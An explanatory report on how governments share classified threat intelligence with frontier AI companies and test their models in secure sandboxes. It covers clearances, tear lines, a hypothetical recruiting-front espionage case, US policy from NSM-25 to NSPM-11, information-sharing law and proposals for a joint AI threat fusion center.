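# Classified Threat Intelligence and Secure Government Testing Sandboxes for Frontier AI Companies

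## What are classified threat intelligence and secure government sandboxes?

Classified threat intelligence is secret government information about who is attacking or misusing computer systems, how they do it and what they want. A secure government sandbox is an isolated, government-controlled computing environment where officials can test a company's AI model, using secret material if necessary. Governments now use both in their dealings with companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

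Leading American AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI know their own models and can see much of what customers ask the models to do. They seldom know what foreign spy services are planning. An intelligence agency may know that, but it cannot judge an unreleased model without access to it. Both worry about theft, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can run the model. A thief can also remove many of the model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse or block dangerous requests.

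### How governments keep secrets

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to approved people because its disclosure would harm national security. In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the main rules. An official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe the damage a leak could cause. The level depends on how severe that damage could be: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Officials who have significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one. For example, if an agency learns that a foreign intelligence service wants to steal an AI company's model weights, the warning itself might be Secret, while the name of the informant who gave it would probably be Top Secret.

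Officials may classify only certain kinds of information, including intelligence sources and methods, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. The information must also be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control, so a company's unreleased model does not become classified under this order merely because it is dangerous. Officials may also classify a collection of harmless items if together they reveal something that no single item does. A list of test questions about pathogens could qualify, even if each question came from a textbook, because the whole list would show which routes to a weapon worry the government most. Information about nuclear weapons falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and is called "restricted data".

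To see a classified document, a person needs an official finding of eligibility (a security clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", which depends on the person's job. An engineer who builds a chatbot's biology filters might need to know how a foreign weapons laboratory has tried to use AI, but would not need to know about submarine patrols, however high the engineer's clearance. Companies need a separate approval called a facility clearance. Without one, a firm can send its cleared security chief to a briefing but cannot keep the classified slides in its office. Under the White House order, an agency head may share classified information with people who lack clearances when necessary to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information stays classified.

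People may discuss, store and process the most sensitive intelligence only in an accredited secure room, known as a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility). The security chief in the example would leave their phone and laptop at the door, read the report inside and return to the company without a copy.

A tear line is the point in an intelligence report below which the text is written for release at a lower classification, so that more people can read it. The term also refers to the text below it. *Tearline Production and Dissemination* sets the US rules. It is a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies. The text below the line must keep the substance of the report and agree with it, but leave out sensitive sources, methods and operational details. For example, a Top Secret report might describe how an agency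 got into a hacking unit's email, with one sentence below the tear line that names the software flaw the unit exploits. An agency generally has seven days to answer a request for a tear line, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

An engineer without a clearance cannot read intelligence that has only been downgraded from Top Secret to Secret. *Keeping Up with the Policymakers*, a War on the Rocks essay on how analysts should write for officials, treats such downgrades as commonplace but calls wholly unclassified tear lines "unexplored terrain". The ODNI directive requires an unclassified version only when a raw, unevaluated report identifies specific American people, places, targets or methods of attack.

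### Threat intelligence, from one address

In a hypothetical case, a foreign military hacking unit rents a server with the internet address 203.0.113.45, which is reserved for examples. Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and code-making agency, learn the address by reading the unit's messages. The address by itself is an indicator, a technical trace that defenders can search for. It becomes threat intelligence when the analysts add who uses it, since when, against whom and why.

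Their report is Top Secret because it would reveal that the NSA can read the messages. The tear line gives only the address, the dates and the advice to check for logins. Security staff at an AI company search their records and find that someone at that address tried a stolen password on a system that guards model weights. They also find that three customer accounts were used from the same address to ask the company's model for help breaking into email servers. The staff change the password, close the accounts and report back what the users requested and which other addresses they used. The NSA's analysts can now look for the unit at addresses they did not know about.

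The newest intelligence is the most useful to a company and often the riskiest to share. Hackers can change servers in an afternoon, and the old address may soon belong to an innocent customer, so companies need the address quickly. But if ten companies block it within an hour of its first use, the hackers may guess that someone is reading their messages, and the NSA loses its source.

For biological or nuclear weapons, the useful intelligence is more likely to be a fact about what a hostile program is trying and failing to do than an address. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues that companies need such facts to turn theoretical risks into effective safeguards. She finds that the channels for sharing them are much less developed than those for cyberattacks, which are common and fairly predictable.

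### Three meanings of "sandbox"

In law and business, a sandbox is an arrangement in which a regulator relaxes or adapts its rules so that firms can test products under supervision. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) uses the word this way when it recommends "regulatory sandboxes", supported by agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, where researchers and firms could quickly test AI tools while committing to share data and results openly.

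In programming, a sandbox is an isolated computer environment where software can run without reaching the rest of the machine or the internet, so that a mistake or an attack does no harm outside it. Developers use sandboxes every day, and most sandboxes have nothing to do with government or secrecy.

A secure government sandbox is a test site that isolates software as a programmer's sandbox does, and adds guards, cleared staff and accredited rooms. American officials tend to use other names for it. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a "testbed" as a facility or mechanism for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". A classified test can meet that standard only in part, since outsiders cannot see or repeat it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for an "AI test range".

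An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Testers can run many evaluations over an ordinary connection to the developer's servers, but if a question contains a secret about, say, the design of a nuclear weapon, sending it would disclose the secret to the company. The agency therefore has to run the model at a secure government site. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, the agency can install a copy. For any other model, the agency needs the developer's cooperation, and the developer has to trust the agency with the weights, its most valuable property.

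Testing sandboxes are also different from secure networks where the government uses AI models. In May 2026, the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Those networks are secure and isolated, but the models are there for soldiers and analysts to use, not for testers to find out what a hostile user could do with them.

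### What passes between companies and government, and who handles it

The government gives companies warnings about spies and hackers, advice on guarding weights, and knowledge of foreign weapons programs that can help a developer decide what its model should refuse. The warnings may also concern distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a rival copy abilities without stealing any weights. Companies give the government access to their models, sometimes before release, and reports of misuse. Hersman would limit these reports to information such as suspicious patterns of activity and high-risk prompts, and would exclude identifiable user logs and trade secrets. A classified evaluation involves sharing in both directions, since officials use secret knowledge to write questions that the company's model then answers.

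Several American bodies take part:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models and is the successor to the department's AI Safety Institute. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).
- The NSA collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks; its AI Security Center works with companies on securing AI.
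- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, looks after the nuclear arsenal and has the expertise to judge what a model knows about nuclear weapons.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure defend their systems.
- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers intelligence abroad, largely from human sources, and analyzes it.

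In October 2024, President Joe Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25, divided the testing work, which was voluntary for the companies, among some of these bodies. The AI Safety Institute became the companies' main point of contact and was to lead unclassified testing. It had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations.

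The instructions for nuclear risk came closest to describing a secure government sandbox. The Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, was to seek the ability to run classified and unclassified tests, some using restricted data, and to find technical and legal ways to move companies' models into its facilities quickly and securely. It was to finish a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. Testers were to examine the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after further training that might make it more capable, since an enemy with the weights could also train it further. Plans for testing chemical and biological risks were less advanced. Biden asked for a roadmap within 210 days and a pilot project within 270, and the roadmap had to consider how to keep others from mistaking the tests for weapons development.

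President Donald Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026. In its fact sheet on the decision, the White House criticized how agencies had adopted AI, citing "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors, but did not criticize classified testing. The public text of the replacement still omits NSM-25's division of testing among Commerce, the NSA and the Energy Department.

### Chronology to June 2026

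- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110. The White House order requires developers of the most powerful models to report how they protect their weights and what their own safety tests find, and directs the Energy Department to plan testbeds for nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats.
- October 24, 2024: Biden signs NSM-25, which the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) describes as the first national security memorandum on AI.
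- January 20, 2025: Trump rescinds the 2023 order on the first day of the new term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. NSM-25 formally remains in place for another 16 months.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan. Most of it concerns faster growth and fewer rules, but the White House also wants the government at the forefront of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. It asks agencies to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, and the bodies it names for this task are all inside government.
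- April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organizations get access. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists among the results a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and 181 usable attacks on the Firefox browser. On April 7 the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve call Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about the risk, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). By early June the model's users have found more than 10,000 serious flaws, as Anthropic reports in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).
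- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which calls for a classified way of deciding which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those that the NSA director finds to pass a threshold of cyber capability.
- June 5, 2026: Trump signs NSPM-11, in which the White House replaces NSM-25 and directs agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies.
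- June 12, 2026: The government forces Anthropic to take down a later version, Mythos 5; access returns on June 30, as Hersman recounts.

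## How does classified intelligence reach a private company?

Suppose the NSA records a phone call in which a foreign intelligence officer tells a superior that their service has set up a fake recruiting firm, Larkfield Talent, to approach engineers at an American AI company. Larkfield has sent three of them a job offer and a coding test containing a hidden program that copies login credentials. One engineer has already run it. The service wants the weights of the company's next model, and the officer plans to meet another of the engineers at a conference in Lisbon in two weeks.

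Larkfield is fictional, but it reflects a real worry. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, as DiMolfetta reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

The NSA has no general duty to tell the company. Under Intelligence Community Directive 191, American spy agencies that learn someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap a person must try to warn the intended victim, but that duty does not cover theft. If the NSA decides to warn the company, it can choose among versions of the warning that reveal more or less.

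| Version | What it contains | What the agency has removed | What the security team can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | The whole account, including the phone call | Nothing | Everything below, with more confidence that the warning is right |
| Secret | The foreign service, Larkfield, the three engineers, the infected computer, the Lisbon meeting | The phone call and the officer | Isolate the computer, cancel the stolen credentials, watch for the next approach |
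| Unclassified tear line | Larkfield's name, the trick with the coding test, a digital fingerprint of the file | The foreign service, the engineers, the target, Lisbon | Search email and computers, warn all staff about Larkfield |
| Public advisory | Foreign spies pose as recruiters to reach AI engineers | Larkfield's name and the file | Remind staff not to run strangers' code |
| Automated feed | The file's fingerprint and Larkfield's web address | All explanation | Block both |

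The information left in versions at lower classification levels is mostly what an alert victim could have found out. Any of the three engineers might have reported Larkfield, so naming the firm reveals little about the source. Only the foreign service, and anyone listening to it, knows that one engineer ran the test and that another is due in Lisbon, so including those details could reveal the surveillance.

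The tear line is enough if the engineers used their work email and work computers. If Larkfield reached them through personal accounts and the test ran on a laptop at home, the search finds nothing and the company needs the names. The Top Secret version adds little that a security team can use, though knowing that a state is behind the attempt might persuade executives to spend more on protecting the weights. An industry expert interviewed for *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, thought the government shared too much technical data that companies could get for themselves and too few assessments of that kind.

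### Clearing people and premises

Someone at the company ordinarily needs a security clearance to receive the Secret version. Executive Order 12968 (1995) sets the basic rules. Investigators look into the person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and an official then decides whether to grant the clearance. People cannot apply for themselves, so a government agency or a company that already holds clearances has to sponsor them. Executive Order 13549 (2010) provides for clearances in private firms without a classified contract. The process usually takes months, and a Top Secret clearance can take more than a year.

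A cleared person may discuss the intelligence only with other cleared people who need to know it. The company's security chief could read the Secret version at an FBI office, then cancel the three engineers' credentials and collect their laptops, but could not tell them why. Disclosing intercepted communications to an unauthorized person is a federal crime. Mitch and colleagues note that clearances allow deeper collaboration but limit how widely the information can be shared inside the company.

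A company obtains a facility clearance under the National Industrial Security Program, which Executive Order 12829 established in 1993. The company needs a sponsor, usually an agency that wants to give it classified work. Officials examine who owns and controls the company, and its senior managers and security officer must obtain their own clearances. This process takes months. Once cleared, the company still needs further approval under the same program before it can keep classified documents.

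For the most sensitive intelligence, the company also needs a secure room that meets Intelligence Community Directive 705. The intelligence agencies' own rooms may not all meet this standard. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a section of the bill that would require an estimate of the cost of bringing them all into compliance.

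When Mitch and colleagues wrote, Google and Microsoft already had arrangements for handling classified information, but newer AI companies often did not. The companies that agreed in May 2026 to put their products on the Pentagon's classified networks now have a stronger reason to set up such arrangements, and the Pentagon has a reason to sponsor those companies.

Foreign investment can delay or block a company's facility clearance. The government considers a company to be under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power to influence its management in a way that could expose secrets or disrupt classified work, even if that power has never been used. A small stake without a board seat may require only a formal board resolution that shuts the investor out of classified matters. An investor with more influence may have to accept cleared American directors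 who oversee security, and a foreign owner with control may have to hand its voting rights to government-approved American citizens. These rules matter to AI companies because several have raised large sums from foreign investors, including sovereign wealth funds.

### One-time briefings

An agency that needs to share intelligence quickly can give someone a one-time briefing. Someone who already has a clearance signs an agreement covering one particular secret and hears the briefing, a process officials call a read-on. For someone without a clearance, the main legal basis is the emergency provision in the 2009 classification order, which covers imminent threats to life and the defense of the homeland.

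An agency can use the emergency provision on the same day. The agency's head would have to decide whether the theft of model weights is a matter of homeland defense, and lawyers could argue that either way. A plot to use a model in a biological attack would qualify much more easily.

Suppose the FBI briefs the company's chief executive about Larkfield in this way. The executive can order new laptops and a review of who has access to the weights, but cannot keep notes or explain the decision to uncleared board members. If the security team has questions the next day, the executive can answer only from memory, if at all.

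### Tear lines and declassification

A tear line can reach far more people at the company than the full report can. The ODNI directive sets deadlines for answering requests, but a company that has never seen the report does not know there is anything to request. An official who has read the full version probably has to ask on its behalf.

An unclassified tear line may still carry limits on sharing. Senders commonly mark such reports with the Traffic Light Protocol, a voluntary set of labels. Red restricts a report to the individuals who receive it. Amber allows sharing with people who need it in the recipient's organization and its clients, green allows sharing with the wider security community, and clear allows publication. Under an amber label, the AI company could warn all its engineers about Larkfield but could not tell a rival.

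Full declassification removes the restrictions. Normally, only the agency that classified the information, or an official with authority over it, can declassify it. The 2009 order allows this even for information that still needs protection, if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. A company can request a declassification review, but if the agency doesn't respond, the company may have to wait a year before it can appeal. A spy agency cannot declassify restricted data about nuclear weapons on its own.

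Once the warning is public, every AI company can use it, including those with no American staff. The foreign service can use it too, and will drop the name Larkfield and start again under another.

### Feeds that hide the source

With an automated feed, a company's machines act on intelligence that nobody there has read. The government's main feed is Automated Indicator Sharing, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). A company signs an agreement and connects a server to its security equipment. The government's server then sends the company indicators such as malicious web addresses. The indicators are unclassified, though some come from classified operations.

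Once the agency decides to release an indicator, the feed delivers it in real time. If the indicator is an address, the company can block it immediately and search old records for it. Because the feed does not explain how the government obtained each indicator, the security team may treat a fingerprint from a spy's laptop like thousands of routine ones.

Another method keeps the indicators classified. Executive Order 13636 (2013) expanded a program called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, which let the government give classified indicators to cleared internet and security providers. The providers used the indicators to filter their customers' traffic without revealing them to the customers. An AI company could gain protection this way without getting security clearances for its staff, but it would learn little about who was targeting its models.

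Neither method helps much with biological and nuclear weapons, where the useful intelligence is seldom a file or an address.

### Foreign staff, weapons data and competitors

AI companies employ many researchers who are not American citizens, and only citizens can hold a full US clearance. Under the 1995 order, an agency can give a foreign national limited access for a particular program if the person has special expertise and investigators can check the previous ten years of their life. The material must also be releasable to the person's home country, and limited access for contractors' staff does not cover intelligence information. So if the engineer who ran Larkfield's test is French, the security chief cannot show them even the Secret version. Hersman considers it neither realistic nor appropriate to share sensitive information widely in companies that employ foreign nationals.

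Export controls also apply to unclassified material. US law can treat giving controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if both people work in the same US office. If a company's testers find that its model can fix a problem that has held up a foreign chemical weapons program, they may need a license to send their results to a colleague who is a foreign national. As Hersman points out, passing on controlled findings can expose a company to civil penalties and criminal liability, so its lawyers may find it safer not to share them at all.

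A long-standing policy also bars the spy agencies from giving American firms foreign trade secrets for competitive advantage, though the CIA's recent briefings on China's AI work appear to break with it, according to the Washington Post story quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026). A warning about Larkfield would not raise this problem, because it concerns an attack on the company and contains nothing about a competitor's products.

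Antitrust law matters mainly when companies pass warnings to each other, because competitors that exchange information about their products or plans can be accused of collusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has tried to avoid this by limiting what its members share. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or preparing for attacks. The Forum credits the first year of sharing with concrete improvements at member companies but gives no examples. In May 2026 it was still exploring how to share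 with governments.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), the main American law on sharing information on cyber threats, tries to deal with both antitrust and liability. It is separate from the cybersecurity agency CISA. The law requires agencies that hold information on cyber threats to have procedures for sharing it outside government, in both classified and unclassified form. It does not give anyone a clearance or compel an agency to release a particular report.

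Most of the act's protections are for companies that share information. They may monitor their own systems and exchange threat information with each other and with the government, and the act protects them from antitrust liability and lawsuits for doing so. They must remove personal information that the law does not allow them to share. What they send is exempt from disclosure under federal and state public records laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the act.

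Congress originally passed the act for ten years, and has since kept it going with short extensions:

- September 30, 2025: The act expires, just before a government shutdown.
- November 12, 2025: Congress revives it through January 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025).
- February 3, 2026: After a second lapse of a few days, Trump signs an extension through September 30, 2026. It applies retroactively from the first expiry, as Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains.
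- September 2026: A stopgap spending law moves the expiry date to December 11, 2026.
- December 8, 2026: House leaders introduce a spending bill that would extend the act to March 19, 2027, as Matishak reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026).

As of December 8, the act was due to expire in three days unless Congress extended it. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a longer renewal. Paul wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035. Their chances should improve in January, when Democrats take over the Senate. Maggie Hassan, the Democrat expected to lead the committee, has co-sponsored a ten-year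 renewal.

Evidence on the harm done by the lapses is thin and mixed. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) includes comments from Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs, who said that some organizations paused their sharing programs during the 2025 lapse. Michael Daniel, who leads an association through which companies share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change", but that the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. Both accounts are impressions from people in the industry. They are consistent if firms already used to sharing carried on while newcomers waited, and many AI companies would be newcomers.

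The act does not mention AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would like Congress to add distillation attacks. The act defines a cybersecurity threat as something that could harm an information system or the data in it. Larkfield's malicious file easily fits that definition. A customer who asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen more contagious is a harder case, because the threat is to people and the chatbot is working normally. A company that reported the request could not count on the act's protection.

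### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

In July 2026 Hersman proposed a permanent joint body, the AI Threat Fusion Center, to share classified information in both directions between the government and AI companies. No law provides for it yet. Hersman saw an opportunity in NSPM-11, which gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with AI companies for sharing threat intelligence and testing security. The memorandum also directed the FBI and ODNI to form "deep, proactive" relationships with the companies, as DiMolfetta reported in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Hersman objects that the administration's guidance concentrates on cyberattacks and treats these partnerships as ad hoc arrangements.

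The center would combine secret intelligence with what companies see on their own systems, and assess the risks. It would run classified evaluations of frontier models, judge whether publishing certain scientific data would be dangerous, and pass on warnings in a crisis. Companies would have a regular channel for reporting suspicious users. Biological risks would be the first priority. Government and company staff would practice responding to simulated crises.

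Hersman expects clearances to remain slow and the number of cleared people to stay small. The center would therefore have a core of cleared experts, with one-time read-ons for the most sensitive subjects and tear lines for everyone else. Agencies and companies would lend it staff and share the cost, which could help the government bring in people whose salaries it cannot match. The center would have its own secure rooms and classified computers.

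Companies would probably stay away if they thought their reports could be used against them. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 a month before the proposal, in a way Hersman calls "seemingly punitive and arbitrary". Hersman would bar regulators and the police from using shared threat data for punitive action, and would protect companies that acted in good faith from liability. The center would be separate from law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection, and companies would have a say in running it.

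Companies could report suspicious activity, high-risk prompts, dangerous outputs, findings about their models' capabilities, and signs that foreign governments were targeting or misusing them. To reduce antitrust risk, the center would combine anonymized data so that companies did not have to send it to each other.

The firewall is the hardest part of the design to make work. If a company reports that a customer seems to be planning a biological attack, the FBI has to be able to act on the report. Hersman wants the center to alert the government in such cases, so the rule would have to shield the company without shielding the customer. It is also unclear whether the rule would cover test results. If officials may stop a release because the center's own evaluation found the model dangerous, companies have a reason to withhold models from the center, but if officials may not use that finding,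 the government has to ignore a danger it knows about.

Hersman's model for oversight is the National Counterterrorism Center, one of the reforms that the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) traces to the commission's findings. The center brings rival agencies together and has legal rules for handling information about Americans, but it did not have to share its governance with commercial competitors.

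### How the IAPS and RAND proposals differ

In its national security playbook, which Hersman quotes, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wants the government to designate a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". Like Hersman's proposed center, this would bring scattered warnings together, but Hersman also calls for a permanent institution with its own classified infrastructure and a role for companies in running it. The playbook also proposes a National AI Reserve Corps of experts whom the government would vet in advance and call up as temporary employees. Hersman suggests borrowing this idea to staff the center. It would address one of the slowest steps, because the experts would already be vetted when a crisis began.

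Mitch and colleagues ask instead how to make AI companies protect their models properly. They studied seven security regimes in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and set out three ways to enforce common standards for AI developers. A fourth option relies on voluntary cooperation.

| RAND model | Who runs it | Which developers it covers | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
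|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new Commerce Department institute, under a law passed by Congress | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | An extension of the government's existing approval program for cloud services | Those that want federal business | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies and other experts | Those that join | Medium to low | Low |
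| Voluntary cooperation | Companies, with help from agencies | Those that choose to cooperate | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgments. Under the strictest model, inspectors could audit a company, try to break into its systems and suspend its operations. This is nearly the opposite of Hersman's firewall, and an agency that did both jobs would almost certainly make companies wary of confiding in it. The two could coexist if the inspectors had no access to what companies told the center.

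Intelligence sharing appears mainly in the voluntary model. Mitch and colleagues recommend giving companies a single federal agency as their contact, because their interviewees found the number of agencies confusing. They suggest that CISA or the NSA might suit intelligence work better than CAISI. They also recommend that intelligence agencies give more priority to threats against AI companies, and would consider an industry group for sharing threats, perhaps within the existing one for information technology firms. The government and the companies should first discuss what each needs, since a security team with too much information can miss what matters.

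### Would a new body remove the obstacles?

A joint center would help most by providing secure premises. A company without a facility clearance could send its cleared security chief to the center's secure room, and foreign investors would matter less because the company would not store any classified information. The center could also sponsor clearances for people whose employers have no classified contract. But an existing agency could do both, and might do so sooner than a new institution.

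It would do little for foreign researchers, who would still depend on tear lines. But the center could improve the tear lines, because its staff would know which details a company needs and could press to keep Larkfield's name in the unclassified version. At present, an NSA analyst who has never worked at an AI company might remove the name as unimportant.

A center with a clear mandate could establish who may receive weapons-related findings under export controls and how to send them. Hersman acknowledges that Congress may need to act on some of the restrictions. Antitrust looks more manageable. The Frontier Model Forum's members already share information under their own agreement. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

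Liability is harder, because a presidential memorandum cannot give a company immunity from private lawsuits. Congress would have to pass a law that covered biological and nuclear misuse as well as cyber threats, and it has struggled for more than a year to renew a popular law on cyber threats alone. Until then, companies might accept the center's warnings and report little in return.

The agencies would also keep control of their own secrets. If the NSA feared that a warning about Lisbon would expose its access to the officer's phone, the center's staff could argue for releasing the warning but could not overrule the NSA. They might not even know the report existed.

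## Does classified intelligence help companies defend themselves?

When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) replied on March 6, asking for classified and unclassified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies. These would be similar to the sharing centers that banks and utilities already have. They would carry warnings about hackers and anything either side noticed about foreign actors misusing models. Anthropic also asked for faster security clearances and regular work with American and allied intelligence agencies to track what adversaries can do with AI.

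Anthropic's main worry was the theft of model weights. US export controls deny China many of the most advanced chips, and training a model takes enormous amounts of computing on such chips. Anyone who stole the weights would get much of what the controls withhold, so Anthropic argued that a single theft could significantly harm the whole system.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) makes a similar case. Protecting a model that many untrusted customers use is technically hard, and companies could need years to develop even the option of defending against a foreign state. CSET therefore wants the NSA and CAISI to start helping now. It also thinks classified data can help testers judge whether a model would be useful to someone making a chemical or biological weapon.

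CSET concedes that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it would reveal sources or methods, but suggests that agencies could still pass on what they have learned from running secure facilities. Agencies can often give such advice without disclosing secrets, so its value doesn't justify a classified channel. The case for the channel depends on agencies knowing things that companies would otherwise miss, and neither Anthropic nor CSET gives an example of a secret warning that stopped an attack on an AI company.

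### What companies learn without secrets

AI companies can learn a lot from their own records. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the director of the Frontier Model Forum told a House subcommittee that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents at every stage of an attack, from scouting a target to stealing its data. Meserole's evidence came from threat reports by Google and Anthropic. Companies can evidently recognize some state hackers among their customers, though government tips may have helped. In the Larkfield case, the company's logs might show that someone used a stolen password, but they would not reveal the meeting planned for Lisbon.

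Security vendors also sell and publish threat intelligence. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) examined 54 attacks and looked for signs of each one in public sources. Public reports from leading vendors ranked first, and they alone covered two-thirds of the attacks even under the study's strict rules for linking a sign to an attack. The result probably overstates how useful public sources are, because the researchers included only attacks that had left at least one observable sign beforehand, which would exclude attacks that only a spy agency could have foreseen.

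Xander Bouwman and colleagues found in 2020 that the threat indicators sold by two leading vendors hardly overlapped, even for hacking groups that both vendors followed. So a third source, such as the NSA, could add a lot.

AI companies can also learn from each other. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 lets its six members exchange, among other things, information about suspected attackers and the technical traces they leave. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, such as a question about a virus that either a vaccine researcher or a terrorist might ask.

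If one member found Larkfield's malicious file, it could send the file's fingerprint to the other five the same day, and nobody would have to declassify anything. But members can share only what at least one of them has noticed.

The Forum wants to bring in more companies, which could make members less candid. Sedenberg and Dempsey (2018) interviewed 16 security practitioners and experts for *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures* and found a trade-off between the size of a sharing group and the trust among its members. The banks' sharing center, widely cited as the model of success, had 7,000 members by 2017. By then, eight of the largest American banks had formed their own smaller group.

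### The 2011 pilot

The Defense Industrial Base Cyber Pilot, which began in 2011, was the most direct test of giving companies classified intelligence. The NSA supplied signatures, which are patterns that security equipment uses to recognize malicious code or suspicious network behavior. AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink used them to filter internet traffic bound for defense contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, according to EPIC, a privacy group that sued for records of the program. The NSA said it would not filter the traffic itself or receive the malicious code the carriers caught.

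Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn called the signatures the government's "special sauce", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. About halfway through the 90-day trial, with some 20 companies taking part, Lynn said the pilot had stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, according to Miles in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*. Lynn did not say how many the contractors would have stopped without it. By then the government had decided to expand the program.

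Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University evaluated the pilot for the Pentagon, which did not release their study. The Washington Post reported in January 2012 that the researchers found the pilot had detected 52 cases of malicious activity, and that only two of those detections came from NSA data the companies did not already have.

Lynn and the researchers probably counted different things. A single hacking campaign can involve hundreds of malicious emails, and a carrier might count each one as an attempted intrusion.

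### Calculating what the secrets added

A simple measure of the added value of secret data is the share of detections that nobody would have made without it:

added value = detections due only to secret data ÷ all detections

In the pilot, 2 of the 52 detections, or about 4 percent, relied on data the companies did not already have. The other 50 may have stopped real attacks.

Two cases are too few for a precise estimate. If the 52 cases were independent and typical, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about half a percent to 13 percent. The result also comes from a particular group of companies. Lockheed Martin had been a target of foreign spies for decades and had a strong security team. A small supplier with no such team might have had data for only ten of the 50 other cases. For that supplier, 42 of the 52 detections, or 81 percent, would have come from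 the NSA's signatures.

Timing can distort the measure too. Suppose the NSA supplies a signature on Monday, the signature stops an attack on Wednesday, and a vendor publishes the same signature on Friday. An evaluator who compares the two lists at the end of the month will conclude that the secret data added nothing, even though no other source had it on Wednesday. To avoid this mistake, the evaluator needs to know when each company received each signature from each source.

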